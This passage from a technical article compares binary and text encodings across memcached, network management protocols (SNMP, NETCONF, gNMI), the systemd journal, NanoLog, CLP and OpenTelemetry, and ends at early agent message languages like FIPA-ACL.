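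At Google's scale, even custom hardware may be worthwhile. Karandikar and colleagues designed a circuit that processes protobuf, and in their tests it was on average 3.8 times as fast as a conventional server. Specialized hardware can also speed up text parsing. Keiser and Lemire mention an experimental JSON parser on a programmable chip that handles tens of gigabytes per second.

### Why public interfaces still use JSON

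Outside these companies, most developers still use REST, a style of web interface in which a program requests a web address and usually gets JSON back. Postman, which makes tools for testing interfaces, asks developers each year which styles they use and lets them choose several. In the *2022 State of the API Report*, 89 percent chose REST and 11 percent chose gRPC, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Postman linked the increase to services inside companies. In the *2023 State of the API Report*, 86 percent chose REST and 11 percent again chose gRPC.

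These surveys cover private as well as public interfaces, and they have no direct question about encoding. A company can send protobuf through a REST interface, as LinkedIn and Atlassian did, so the surveys give only a rough idea of how common JSON is.

The provider of a public interface doesn't control the programs that use it. Its customers work in many programming languages, and to use protobuf each would have to obtain the schema, generate code from it and keep it up to date. With JSON, a developer can type a request, read the answer and start writing a program. Protobuf would save the provider some computing, but its customers would do much of the extra work.

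Browsers and network equipment have also made gRPC harder to offer in public. A web page can't make ordinary gRPC calls, so it needs a variant called gRPC-Web and a translator between the page and the server. Atlassian wanted to use gRPC in 2019, but its load balancers on Amazon's cloud didn't support it. Akamai made its gRPC support generally available only in August 2026 (Akamai, *gRPC in General Availability*, 2026). In July 2026, 18 years after Google released protobuf, Kumari and Sloan (2026) registered its media types, the standard labels that identify a format in web and email messages.

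Some providers now offer both kinds of interface. OpenSearch, an open-source search system, has added gRPC as an alternative to its REST interface for applications that move a lot of data. Few go as far as the blockchain network Sui, whose foundation disabled the JSON-RPC interface on its main network's servers in July 2026. Sui's *JSON-RPC Migration Guide* directs developers to gRPC for real-time access and to GraphQL for more complex queries. GraphQL servers normally reply in JSON, so even Sui still offers a readable option.

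## Which systems went back from binary to text?

Memcached, a widely used cache, gained a binary protocol in 2008. Its developers later deprecated that protocol in favor of a new text one, mainly because the binary protocol was poorly designed. Readability had little to do with their decision. Network operators also turned to text to configure their equipment, partly because they had to read and compare configurations, but they kept a binary protocol for monitoring.

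### One memcached request in three protocols

Memcached keeps copies of data in memory so that a website can fetch them without querying its database. The site stores each value under a name, called a key, and most requests look up a value by its key. One server can answer millions of requests per second, so Memcached's developers had good reason to save bytes and processing time.

Memcached's *Binary Protocol* shows a request for the value stored under the key Hello:

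```
80                        request
00                        command: get
00 05                     key length: 5
00                        length of extra fields: 0
00                        data type (reserved for future use)
00 00                     virtual bucket
00 00 00 05               length of everything after the header: 5
00 00 00 00               number for the server to copy into its reply
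00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00   version number of the item
48 65 6C 6C 6F            Hello
```

In memcached's binary protocol, a request for the value of the key `Hello` takes 29 bytes, 24 for the header and five for the key. In the meta protocol, a text protocol that memcached introduced in 2019, the same request is `mg Hello v`, which takes 12 bytes with its line ending. Here `mg` stands for "meta get", and `v` is the flag for returning the value.

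If the stored value is World, and the number that clients can attach to an item (its flags) is zero, the three protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Request | Reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 11 bytes | 29 bytes | 40 bytes |
| Binary | 29 bytes | 33 bytes | 62 bytes |
| Meta text | 12 bytes | 13 bytes | 25 bytes |

The binary protocol's messages are the largest because each one has the full header, even when it doesn't need all the fields. The last 12 bytes of the header above are all zeros. A failed request is even more wasteful. If the key doesn't exist, the binary reply takes 33 bytes, nine of which spell out "Not found" in English, while the meta protocol's reply, `EN`, takes four with the line ending.

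The table slightly exaggerates the meta protocol's advantage, because the binary reply also includes the flags and the item's version number. A meta client can request both by adding the letters `f` and `c`. With the values in the documentation's example, where the flags are a ten-digit number, the exchange then takes 44 bytes, still well below the binary exchange's 62. The difference also matters less for larger values. With a 1,000-byte value, the meta exchange in the table would be only about 3 percent smaller than the binary one.

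A better binary header would have removed most of this overhead. Memcached's *ProtocolV3*, an old, abandoned proposal, made most header fields optional and used one byte to indicate which were present. The shortest get command would have taken six bytes, and a request for Hello would have been about as short as in either text protocol.

### Was the binary protocol faster?

Memcached users disagreed about how its binary and text protocols compared in *Binary vs text protocol efficiency* (Jain, 2013), an online discussion. David Terei had tested both protocols on a 12-core server. With one client machine and eight connections, the server handled 933,000 requests per second in binary and 767,000 in text, a 22 percent advantage for binary. With 30 client machines, it handled 2.7 million requests per second in either protocol. Terei suspected that another part of the system, such as the operating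 system, had become the bottleneck.

Another user reported gains of 25 to 33 percent in a benchmark. But Brian Moon found no noticeable difference in a real application, because memcached wasn't what slowed it down. Memcached's maintainer, who goes by dormando, replied that nothing inherent in the binary protocol made simple requests faster.

These were informal tests by individual users, but they don't suggest that binary was slower in 2013. The maintainers' later criticism of its "poor efficiency" makes more sense as a complaint about wasted bytes and the way the server sent replies. Memcached's *ReleaseNotes160* (2020) explains that older versions usually made a separate system call (a request to the operating system) for each reply, especially with the binary protocol. Clients using the original text protocol could avoid this by requesting several keys in one command.

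Version 1.6.0 began sending several replies with one system call in all the protocols. By the estimate in the release notes, even an average of 1.5 keys per call could reduce the server's processor use by up to 25 percent. This is about as large as the advantage Terei had measured for binary, but the change was unrelated to the encoding.

### Why memcached's developers gave up on binary

Memcached introduced its binary protocol for new features as well as speed. *ReleaseNotes140* (2009) called it "a new feature that brings new features". For example, a client could now tell the server to delete an item only if nobody had changed it since the client last read it, or send many changes and receive a reply only when one failed. The developers promised to support the text protocol indefinitely but warned that some new features might be available only in binary.

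Ten years later, dormando (2019) asked the mailing list in *binary protocol?* whether anyone liked the binary protocol apart from those features. Nobody defended the encoding, but one user pointed out that only the binary protocol supported SASL, a standard way for clients to log in. Within an hour, dormando suggested a simple login for the text protocol, in which the client stores a username and password as if they were an ordinary item.

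Memcached's developers deprecated its binary protocol in March 2020. They still fix it but no longer add features. Memcached's *Protocols* lists their reasons: security problems, poor efficiency that kept large users away, few features and little room to add more, a login system that rarely worked, and the difficulty of writing clients.

The most serious security problems became public in 2016, when *Memcached 1.4.32 and earlier buffer overflow* (dormando, 2016) announced fixes for three bugs that could let an attacker run code on the server. Two were in the code that parsed binary messages, and the third was in the binary protocol's login. Administrators who couldn't install the fix could avoid all three by starting memcached with the binary protocol turned off.

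The binary header makes this kind of mistake easy. It includes the length of the key and the length of everything after the header, and the server subtracts the first from the second to find the length of the value. An attacker can claim that a ten-byte key fits inside a five-byte message, which gives the value a length of −5. A server that doesn't check for this may write data outside the memory it has set aside. HTTP/1.1 has a similar weakness, since it also lets a sender give contradictory lengths. Using text didn't make memcached's code safe either. In the month the developers deprecated binary, they also fixed a bug in the new meta protocol that let outsiders crash the server (Memcached, 2020).

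The binary protocol was hard to extend because it used a separate command number for each variation of a command. Requests for a value took four numbers: one for a plain request, one to include the key in the reply, one to get a reply only if the key existed, and one to combine the last two. In the meta protocol, each option is a letter that clients add to the command, so they can combine options freely.

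The developers used this flexibility to deal with a common cache problem. When a popular item expires, hundreds of clients may ask the database for the same data at once. Memcached's *Meta Text Protocol* solves this with the option `N30`, which creates an empty item for 30 seconds if the key is missing. The first client receives `W`, which means it should fetch the data. The others receive `Z`, which means another client is already fetching it. A binary protocol could have offered the same option, but the fixed header of 2008 left little room for it.

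Large users had little reason to switch from memcached's text protocol. Facebook's *Introducing mcrouter* (2014) describes mcrouter, software that sits between clients and memcached servers and handled almost 5 billion requests per second at peak. Mcrouter used the original text protocol because every memcached client already supported it. The text protocol also made new clients easier to write, since they had to do little more than send and split lines of text.

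Readability probably helped those programmers, but Memcached's maintainers don't list it among their reasons. They chose text because it was flexible and simple, and because existing clients already used it. The meta protocol isn't especially readable. A reply such as `VA 2 t78 f1` means little to someone who hasn't learned the codes. Keys that aren't plain ASCII appear in base64, so the Japanese word テスト becomes `44OG44K544OI`.

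### What network operators wanted from text

Network operators had a stronger reason to want readable messages. An operator may run thousands of routers and switches, and has to both monitor and configure them. Monitoring means collecting measurements, such as how much traffic has passed through each connection, while configuration means setting how the equipment behaves, such as which traffic a router should block.

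The IETF designed SNMP, the Simple Network Management Protocol, in the late 1980s to do both. SNMP identifies each variable on a device by a series of numbers. The number of bytes received on a router's first interface is 1.3.6.1.2.1.2.2.1.10.1, which SNMP encodes as:

`06 0A 2B 06 01 02 01 02 02 01 0A 01`

The first byte marks an identifier and the second gives its length, ten bytes. The byte 2B combines the first two numbers, 1 and 3, and each remaining byte holds one number. To find out what the identifier means, a person needs a decoder and a schema, which SNMP calls a MIB module.

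By 2001, operators were telling the IETF that its management protocols didn't meet their needs, especially for configuration. In June 2002, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, held a three-day workshop for operators and protocol developers. *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schoenwaelder, 2003) reports what they agreed on.

The operators wanted to save a device's whole configuration as text, load it again later, and process it with ordinary tools. One such tool was diff, which compares two files line by line. Suppose a web server stops accepting connections after a change to a router. The operator can compare yesterday's configuration with today's:

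```
- permit tcp any host 192.0.2.10 eq 443
+ permit tcp any host 192.0.2.10 eq 434
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. Someone has typed 434 instead of 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. If the operator also keeps configurations under version control, which records every change to a file, it can find out who made the mistake and restore the earlier version.

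Text alone isn't enough for diff to be useful, so the operators added that devices must not arbitrarily reorder lists such as the rules that permit or block traffic. If a router returned its rules in a different order each time, diff would report dozens of changes even if none of the rules had changed.

The operators already had a text interface. Most routers accept typed commands, which operators could save as a series and replay. But the workshop found this interface hard for programs to use. The same command could behave differently on two devices from one manufacturer, and the format of the output could change with each software version. A program that expects a number in the third column may then fail or read the wrong one, though a person would adapt easily. Many devices also had web pages for configuration, and the workshop called extracting information from those pages "extremely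 painful".

XML was a compromise between the two. Its named tags let programs find each value reliably, and people could still read the result. The workshop called XML "rather verbose" and said it would require either more bandwidth or more processing for compression. The operators still strongly supported XML-based configuration, while the protocol developers reached only a rough consensus in favor. Size matters less for configurations than for traffic counters because configurations change far less often.

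### Complaints that had nothing to do with encoding

The workshop recorded 20 observations about SNMP. Nearly all were critical, but none mentioned its binary encoding. A new encoding would not have solved most of the problems they described.

The operators often couldn't retrieve or change a device's full configuration through SNMP because manufacturers hadn't made all the settings available. MIB modules sometimes arrived years after the features they described. Some devices crashed when an operator used SNMP, and others returned wrong data. Manufacturers had little incentive to improve their SNMP support because they had already built commands that operators could type for the same settings.

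SNMP also worked at the wrong level for operators. Operators think in terms of tasks, such as connecting a new customer, but SNMP offers a long list of individual variables. The workshop compared MIB modules to a list of ingredients without a recipe. A single task could require a series of changes, and if one failed halfway through, the program had to work out how to undo the ones already made.

Even the complaints about speed had other causes. SNMP was reasonably quick at collecting a few values from many devices but slow at retrieving a large table from one. The workshop blamed this partly on the requirement to return entries in a fixed order, even if the device stored them in a different order. SNMP also provided no way to ask a device for a total or summary, so the device had to send all the underlying data.

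The IETF responded with NETCONF, the Network Configuration Protocol, which it first published in 2006. NETCONF sends configurations as XML, so the setting that turns on an interface might look like this:

```
<interface>
  <name>eth0</name>
  <enabled>true</enabled>
</interface>
```

NETCONF also addressed several complaints about how SNMP worked. On devices that support these features, an operator can prepare a new configuration without activating it, check it for errors, and then apply all the changes at once. The operator can also have the device restore the old configuration unless someone confirms the new one within a set time, which helps if a mistake cuts off the operator's own connection. The IETF later added YANG, a schema language for describing the settings.

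None of these features requires XML. RESTCONF, a later protocol, uses the same YANG schemas with either XML or JSON, and CORECONF uses them with CBOR, a binary format, for devices with little power or bandwidth. Operators wanted a text format because they needed to read and compare configurations. They also needed to make a set of changes safely, but a binary protocol could have provided that.

### Why monitoring stayed binary

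The 2002 workshop concluded that getting rid of SNMP was "not an option", because SNMP worked reasonably well for monitoring and most network equipment supported it. Monitoring programs read traffic counters every few minutes and turn them into graphs and alarms, so people rarely need to see the messages themselves.

The Internet Architecture Board held a second workshop in December 2024 to find out what had changed. According to *Report from the IAB Workshop on the Next Era of Network Management* (Hardaker and Dhody, 2026), operators still use SNMP extensively for monitoring, and many still rely heavily on typed commands for configuration. In a survey before the workshop, operators preferred NETCONF for configuration but made little use of it for monitoring. The report records what participants said without verifying it, so it is better evidence of their experience than of exact market shares.

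Some complaints about SNMP now also apply to NETCONF. Many devices don't make all their settings available through NETCONF and YANG, and the standard schemas lag behind new features. Engineers who know a manufacturer's typed command may have trouble finding the matching entry in a YANG schema. Participants also said that the tools almost matter more than the protocols. These problems persisted after the change from binary to XML, which suggests that the encoding had not caused them.

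Some participants regretted the choice of XML itself, according to Hardaker and Dhody. XML had become less popular with programmers by then, and JSON was a simpler readable text format.

For the largest volumes of monitoring data, some operators have moved to a newer binary protocol, the gRPC Network Management Interface (gNMI), which sends protobuf messages over gRPC. It came from OpenConfig, a group of network operators that includes Google. A program using SNMP usually asks each device for its counters repeatedly, whereas one using gNMI can subscribe once and then receive updates at regular intervals or whenever a value changes.

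Encoding matters more here than in configuration because there is more data. Suppose an operator has 1,000 routers with 500 interfaces each, and collects 20 counters per interface every ten seconds. That is a million values per second. In XML, `<in-octets>123456789</in-octets>` takes 32 bytes, while a protobuf field with the same number can take five. At a million values per second, that is a difference of 27 megabytes per second.

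gNMI gives up part of this saving because it normally sends the names that identify each counter as text inside the protobuf message. The messages therefore take more space, but a person with the standard gNMI schema can decode them without a separate schema for every kind of router. gNMI can also carry a configuration as JSON inside a protobuf message, so that a readable payload travels in a binary envelope.

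This change is far from complete. The 2024 workshop found that operators often want devices to send updates by themselves, but that the feature isn't yet widely available. Many still request data at intervals. Prometheus, a popular monitoring system that the survey also mentions, accepted measurements in both text and protobuf until 2017, when version 2.0 dropped protobuf. It later brought protobuf back to support a new kind of histogram. So even in monitoring, the choice depends on the type of data and the available software, as well as the volume of data.

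### Binary XML

XML's size led other engineers to design binary versions of it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published one, Efficient XML Interchange (EXI), as a standard in 2011. An EXI encoder replaces tags with short codes, which may take only a few bits where the schema allows few possibilities. It also keeps a table of repeated text, much as HPACK does for HTTP headers, and can compress the result further.

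A decoder can turn EXI back into XML, so people can still inspect the data. But with the default settings it doesn't recover the original text exactly. Comments are lost, and a number may be written differently, for example as `7` instead of `+07`, though the data means the same to a program. A sender that needs the comments or the original number formatting has to turn on options that preserve them.

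The web hardly used EXI. Browsers never supported it, so a website that sent it would have needed extra software to decode it on every visitor's computer. Browsers already supported ordinary compression, which removed much of XML's repetition. Web developers were also moving from XML to JSON, which made a better encoding for XML less useful.

EXI did find a use in electric vehicle charging. The international standard ISO 15118 uses it for messages between cars and charging stations, for example about how much power a car needs. The standard defines the schemas in advance and requires manufacturers to support EXI, so they don't face the problem it had on the web, where its benefit was too small to make everyone adopt new software. Readability played at most a small part in that failure, since web developers could have used decoders too.

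### Cap'n Web

Kenton Varda was the main author of the open-source version of protobuf, a binary format, and later created another, Cap'n Proto. In September 2025, Cloudflare released Varda's Cap'n Web, a system for remote calls between browsers and servers that sends its messages as JSON text.

Cap'n Web keeps an important idea from Cap'n Proto called promise pipelining. Suppose a web page has to log a user in and then request that user's profile. Normally, the page would wait for the login to finish before requesting the profile. With pipelining, it can send both requests at once, because the profile request can refer to the login's result, and the server fills in that result once it has it. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the page waits about 100 milliseconds instead of 200.

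A more compact encoding would save far less time in this example. If the JSON messages were 200 bytes larger than binary ones, they would take an extra 0.16 milliseconds to send over a 10-megabit-per-second line. So Varda could use a less efficient encoding and still keep most of the benefit of the original design.

Browsers' built-in JSON parsers help keep the Cap'n Web library under 10 kilobytes when compressed, and developers don't have to write schemas. But at its release, Cap'n Web didn't check the types of incoming data at runtime, so a server that expected a number had to check that a malicious client hadn't sent something else.

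JSON has no type for dates, so Cap'n Web represents midnight UTC on September 10, 2025 as `["date",1757462400000]`. The number is the milliseconds since the start of 1970, which few people could convert to a date without a program. The browser's existing tools are probably a more important reason for using JSON than readability, though Cap'n Web's documentation presents human-readable messages as an advantage over Cap'n Proto. Cloudflare still uses Cap'n Proto in its own server software, where it controls both ends of the connection and the limits of a web browser don't apply.

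## What happened to plain-text logs?

A log is a program's record of what it has done, such as accepting a login or failing to open a file. Engineers read logs to find out why something broke, and security staff read them to trace a break-in. Because people were their main readers, logs stayed in plain text long after many network protocols had become binary. Large companies now produce far more log data than anyone can read, and some store it in a compact form that a program turns back into text on request.

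### Syslog and grep

Programs on Unix systems traditionally send their log messages to syslog, a service that adds them to text files. syslog-ng, named after one such service, explains this example from the 2009 standard (shown here without an invisible marker for the character encoding):

```
<34>1 2003-10-11T22:14:15.003Z mymachine.example.com su - ID47 - 'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8
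```

The number 34 combines a category, 4, with a severity, 2, as 4 × 8 + 2. The 1 is the format version. The time, the machine and the program follow, and dashes stand for missing values. The rest is a sentence for people. A user called lonvick tried and failed to switch to root, the administrator's account.

An administrator can find this line with grep, a standard tool that prints every line containing a given piece of text. It works on any program's text log, whatever its format. Writing the log is just as easy, since a programmer only has to print a sentence.

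The sentence is harder for a program to interpret, because nothing in it marks lonvick as a username. To count failed logins, programmers usually write a pattern that takes the word after "failed for". If the next version of su prints "denied to lonvick" instead, the pattern matches nothing and the count drops to zero without an error. systemd's *Introducing the Journal* says such patterns make the wording of every message part of the sending program's interface, which its developers never intended.

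Searching is also slow, because grep reads the whole file and takes twice as long when the file doubles in size. *CLP* (Rodrigues, Luo and Yuan, 2021) reports that eBay produced 1.2 petabytes of logs a day in 2018 and puts the cost of storing them at $56 million a year. An index of the words speeds up searches but takes up space. In the paper's example, an index and the compressed logs together took 41 percent of the original size, and the paper says companies can keep indexed logs for only a few weeks.

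### The dispute over the systemd journal

In November 2011, Lennart Poettering and Kay Sievers of Red Hat proposed the journal, a binary replacement for syslog's files. They were developing systemd, which starts and supervises the services on a Linux machine, and wanted its status command to show a service's last ten or so log lines. With syslog, the command would have had to search every log file, and the result would have been unreliable, because any program could log messages under the Apache web server's name and syslog would record them without checking.

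A journal entry consists of named fields. This is a shortened version of the developers' example:

```
MESSAGE=User harald logged in
MESSAGE_ID=422bc3d271414bc8bc9570f222f24a9
LOGIN_USER=500
_COMM=systemd-logind
_PID=4711
_HOSTNAME=waldi
```

The program supplies the first three fields. The journal adds the ones that begin with an underscore, and the program can't fake them. MESSAGE_ID is a random number that a developer chooses once for a type of event, here a login. Searches can match this number instead of the sentence, so the developer can correct the sentence later without breaking them.

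On disk, the journal stores each distinct field once, and every entry with that field refers to the field's position in the file. A million entries from the machine waldi therefore share one copy of its name. The journal also indexes the fields, so a program can find an entry among a million in roughly 20 steps instead of reading them all. A field can hold arbitrary bytes, such as the memory of a crashed program.

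The developers also wanted to stop intruders from editing the log without being noticed. In their design, each entry has a hash, a short number calculated from the entry's data and the previous entry's hash. Altering entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. An intruder could recalculate them all, so the administrator has to regularly save the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't overwrite it.

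The released journal uses a related method, Forward Secure Sealing. It seals new entries at regular intervals with a secret key, derives the next key from it, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine finds only the current key, so they can't reseal earlier entries. They can still delete files or log false entries from then on.

Early reactions to the journal were mostly negative and focused on its binary format, according to Slashdot's *Red Hat's Linux Changes Raise New Questions*. Like the network operators who wanted text configurations, administrators wanted to use ordinary tools, but they needed systemd's own program, journalctl, to read the journal. This was most awkward when a machine wouldn't start. An administrator who started it from a rescue disk could read text logs with whatever tools the disk had, but could read the journal only if they included a recent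 enough journalctl.

systemd had partly prepared for this. Its design goals required journal files to be readable on another computer, even one with a different kind of processor, and without the journal service running. But the developers also declined to standardize the format and reserved the right to change it, which discouraged anyone else from writing a reader. They later published a description, though systemd's *Journal File Format* warns that the code is right wherever the two disagree.

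Critics also worried about damaged files. If a disk error destroys part of a text log, grep can still read the lines before and after it. In the journal, the same error may damage a field that thousands of entries share. The journal reduces the risk of corruption by adding data only at the end of the file and changing little besides the header, so a crash during writing should leave older entries intact.

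Several of the benefits claimed for the journal did not require a binary format. *RFC 5424* (Gerhards, 2009) had already given syslog a field for message types and a section for structured data, though the journal's developers replied that the main syslog software made little use of the new standard. Programs can also chain hashes of text lines, or keep an index of the text in a separate file. A developer of rsyslog, a widely used syslog program, warned readers on dotat.at of a probable bias, then went through the proposal's list of faults one by one.

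The journal and syslog could coexist because the journal can pass each message on to syslog, which writes it as the usual line of text. This stores messages twice but keeps old scripts working. In July 2013, people on the Fedora mailing list (2013) debated whether this Linux distribution should keep including syslog by default. Poettering called it a question of "finding the right balance" and told a critic that anyone could still install syslog and carry on as before. Fedora dropped syslog from the default installation in its next release. The journalctl command prints journal entries as lines much like syslog's, so people can still search them with grep.

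### NanoLog leaves out the sentence

The journal still stores each message's wording. NanoLog, a logging system for C++ programs from Stanford University, records only the values that change and rebuilds the sentence later. Its developers needed faster logging for RAMCloud, a storage system that answered a request in 5 microseconds but took a full microsecond to log one message. Yang and Ousterhout (2017), in *NanoLog*, use a message with these parts as an example:

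```
Time       1473057128.133777014
File       src/LogCleaner.cc
Line       826
Function   TombstoneRatioBalancer
Severity   NOTICE
Wording    Using tombstone ratio balancer with ratio = 0.400000
```

Printed as text, with the characters that separate the parts, it takes 129 bytes, not counting a final line ending. Formatting it took 850 nanoseconds, and a disk that writes 250 megabytes per second needs another 500 to store it. Only the time and the ratio differ from one occurrence to the next. Everything else is already in the program's source code, in a statement roughly like this:

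`NANO_LOG(NOTICE, "Using tombstone ratio balancer with ratio = %lf", ratio);`

The text in quotation marks is the format string, and `%lf` shows where the number goes. NanoLog handles the statement in three stages.

When the developer compiles the program, NanoLog gives the statement an ID and saves its format string, file name, line number and severity in a dictionary. It then replaces the statement with code written for exactly these arguments. SoByte (2021) reproduces the code for a similar message. While the program runs, this code copies the ID, the time and the ratio into a buffer in memory. A background thread, running alongside the main work, shortens the numbers and writes them to disk. To read the log, someone runs a decompressor, which looks up each ID and puts the values back into the sentence.

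The stored record might look like this:

| Part of the message | Bytes as text | Bytes in NanoLog |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 | 2 |
| File, line, function, severity, wording and spaces | 101 | 1 |
| Ratio | 8 | 8 |
| Header and size code | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 129 | 13 |

The single byte for the wording is the ID, which fits if the program has no more than 256 log statements. The time takes two bytes because NanoLog stores the number of processor cycles since the previous message, and two bytes cover about 22 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. After a gap of one second, the time would take four bytes and the whole record 15 bytes.

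The ratio takes eight bytes either way, so almost all of the saving comes from leaving out what the dictionary already contains. NanoLog also shortens whole numbers. Bhayani explains in *NanoLog* that a small one takes one byte, plus half a byte to record its size. NanoLog copies text values, such as a user-chosen file name, in full.

*NanoLog* (Yang, Park and Ousterhout, 2018) reports logging up to 80 million simple messages per second. Logging a message typically delayed the program by 8 nanoseconds in small tests and 18 in real applications. The software's documentation, also titled *NanoLog*, gives a median delay of 8 nanoseconds for the tombstone message, compared with 165 to 2,610 for five other logging systems.

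These figures leave out the work NanoLog moves elsewhere. At full speed, the background thread uses a whole processor core and all the disk's bandwidth, and each of the program's threads needs a megabyte of memory. If the program crashes, it can lose the messages still in its buffers, which may be the ones an engineer most wants to see.

Producing the text still takes time, about 1.3 microseconds per message. But Yang and Ousterhout point out that people never read most production logs, so much of this work is unnecessary. Programs that analyze the log can use the compact records directly, which made them more than eight times as fast in the 2018 tests because they had less data to read. A developer chasing a bug, though, has to decompress the log first. SoByte calls doing this by hand on live logs "a very bad experience" and recommends NanoLog only where speed is critical.

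### CLP compresses text that already exists

NanoLog works only if developers build it into their program. The Compressed Log Processor, or CLP, starts from finished text, so it can also handle old logs and programs whose source code is unavailable. Rodrigues and colleagues show how it encodes a line like this one:

```
2020-01-02T03:04:05.007 INFO Task task_12 assigned to container: [NodeAddress:172.128.0.57, ContainerID:container_15], operation took 0.335 seconds
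```

CLP separates the line into a time, the values that vary, and the remaining text, which it calls the log type. It stores the log type in one dictionary, here as number 4, and values that are likely to recur in another:

```
Log type 4    INFO Task _ assigned to container: [NodeAddress:_, ContainerID:_], operation took _ seconds
Variable 8    task_12
Variable 9    172.128.0.57
Variable 10   container_15
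Message       1577934245007   4   8 9 10   0x3FD570A3D70A3D71
```

The message now consists of the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970, the log type, three references to the variable dictionary, and the number 0.335 in binary. Messages of the same type share one copy of the wording. CLP then groups the times, log types and variables separately and compresses each group with Zstandard, a general-purpose compressor, which finds more repetition in this arrangement.

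CLP has to guess which words are variables. A wrong guess makes the compressed log larger but doesn't change the decompressed text. If a program that counts failed logins by pattern guesses wrong, its count will be wrong.

Recovering the exact text of a log requires care with numbers. Ordinary 32-bit binary turns 2.3456789 into 2.3456788 and doesn't record whether a program printed 0.1 or 0.100. Engineers at Uber replaced this encoding with one that stores the digits as a whole number, along with how many digits the program printed and the position of the decimal point. For example, it stores 0.335 as the number 335, with four digits printed and the decimal point three places from the right. A number that doesn't fit this format goes into the dictionary as text. Uber's *Reducing Logging Cost by Two Orders of Magnitude using CLP* reports that the new encoding was also two to three times as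 fast as the old one.

To search the compressed log, CLP looks in the dictionaries first. Suppose an engineer searches for `Task * assigned to container*:172.128*`, where each asterisk stands for any text. `172.128*` could be the beginning of a network address or of a decimal number, and `container*` could belong to the fixed wording or to a value such as container_15, so CLP tries six interpretations. One leads to log type 4 and variable 9, so CLP looks for messages with those two numbers and turns only the matches back into text.

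Rodrigues and colleagues compared CLP with standard tools:

| Tool | Original size divided by stored size | How much faster CLP searched |
|---|---|---|
| CLP | 32.2 | |
| gzip | 16.4 | |
| Splunk Enterprise | 2.9 | 4.2 times |
| Elasticsearch | 1.75 | 1.3 times |
| ripgrep, a fast version of grep | | 7.8 times |

Splunk and Elasticsearch save little space because they build indexes. CLP searched only slightly faster than Elasticsearch, but it used about one-eighteenth of the storage. These results come from tests by CLP's developers, who now run a company, YScope, based on it.

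How well compression works depends heavily on the logs. *DeLog* (2026) found that the advantage of log-specific compression over LZMA, a general-purpose compressor, shrank to 1.1 times on production logs from Volcano Engine, a cloud service.

Uber adopted part of CLP for Spark, its data analysis system, which could produce 200 terabytes of logs on a busy day. Uber had been deleting the logs after three days, and the constant writing was wearing out its disks. Engineers had turned off routine messages to reduce the load, although the logs' users wanted more detail. CLP compressed the logs by a factor of 169. Storing a month of logs then cost $10,000 a year instead of a projected $1.8 million, and Uber turned the routine messages back on.

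Most of this saving came from ordinary compression. Uber had installed only the first phase of CLP, which compressed its logs 5 to 8 percent better than Zstandard did on the raw text. By that measure, Zstandard alone would have shrunk them by a factor of about 160. Raymond's advice to keep text and compress it would have solved Uber's storage problem almost as well. The complete CLP method compressed the logs 2.16 times as well as Zstandard, and it also lets people search them without fully decompressing them.

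Uber's engineers could keep using their existing log viewers after a small change. If a file has CLP's extension, the viewer decompresses the part the user asks for. Otherwise it reads the file as before.

### One schema in two encodings

Many programs now avoid the guessing by logging named fields, often as JSON, which is still text but no longer prose. *μSlope* (Wang, Gibson and colleagues, 2024), which describes a successor to CLP for such logs, shows the same event with `"task": "task_12"` as a field of its own.

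OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and measurements from programs, supports both text and binary. The *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* defines the messages once, in a protobuf schema. A program can send them as binary protobuf over gRPC or HTTP, or as JSON over HTTP. Over HTTP, a header identifies the encoding, and the server has to reply in the same one. The default is binary protobuf over HTTP, but a developer who wants to read the messages can select JSON if the library supports it.

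Since both encodings follow the same schema, a program can convert one to the other without guessing. But a person can't always understand the JSON without the schema. OpenTelemetry requires numbers instead of names for values from a fixed list, so an operation that a server performed appears as `"kind": 2`, not SPAN_KIND_SERVER.

The binary version also saves less than NanoLog does. If a program logs a complete sentence, OpenTelemetry sends the whole sentence every time. Servers must accept messages compressed with gzip, which can remove much of this repetition.

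### What it takes to get the text back

qlog writes JSON as events happen, but NanoLog and CLP store compact records and produce the exact text only when someone asks for it. Their users then depend on the decoder and the dictionary for as long as they keep the logs. Without the dictionary, an engineer who opens the 13-byte record can recover the number 0.4 at best. The journal is more forgiving, since much of a journal file is ordinary text between binary numbers.

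The wrong dictionary can do more harm than a missing one, because it can produce false messages that look normal. Suppose statement 7 in Monday's version of a program is `ratio = %lf`, and on Tuesday a developer adds a log statement that moves `disk usage = %lf` into its place. If someone decodes Monday's log with Tuesday's dictionary, a ratio of 0.4 may appear as a disk usage of 0.4. One version of *NanoLog* builds a new library and decompressor each time the developer compiles the program, so its users have to keep the right decompressor with each log. The other version writes the dictionary into the log file, so its users don't have to do this.

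CLP also stores its dictionaries with the compressed messages. This takes little space because thousands of messages share each entry. Small devices may have no room for the dictionary. Pigweed, a set of software components for such devices, replaces the format string `Battery Voltage: %d mV` with the four bytes `d9 28 47 8e` and sends the voltage in two more. In a slightly longer example, the message shrinks from 49 bytes to 15, and the device no longer has to store the 41-byte format string. The manufacturer keeps the strings in a database elsewhere. Pigweed calculates the four bytes from the string itself, so one database can cover every version of the software, as long as nobody deletes old entries that running devices still use.

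## What do AI agents send each other, and what would a compact format save?

AI agents mostly send each other text, either as sentences or as data in JSON. Turning these messages into binary would save almost no time, because a language model takes far longer to write a message than a network takes to deliver it. A format that needs fewer tokens can save much more time. Earlier software agents were ordinary programs that could produce a message in milliseconds, but some had to send it over a slow mobile phone connection, so delivery could take longer than writing.

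### The agent languages of the 1990s

Early agent systems used their own simple languages, so agents from different systems had trouble communicating, according to Jander and Lamersdorf's *Compact and Efficient Agent Messaging*. One attempt at a common language, in the early 1990s, was the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML). The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, later standardized a similar language, FIPA-ACL.

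A FIPA-ACL message begins with its purpose, such as inform, request or refuse. In this example, a shop's agent tells a buyer's agent a price:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name shop)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name buyer))
  :content "((price item150 40))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology shop-prices)
```

According to *FIPA Compliant Agents*, the only mandatory part of a message is its purpose, and the content can be in any language. The `:language` field names that language, and the `:ontology` field names a shared vocabulary, which both agents need in order to agree on what "price" means and whether 40 is in dollars.

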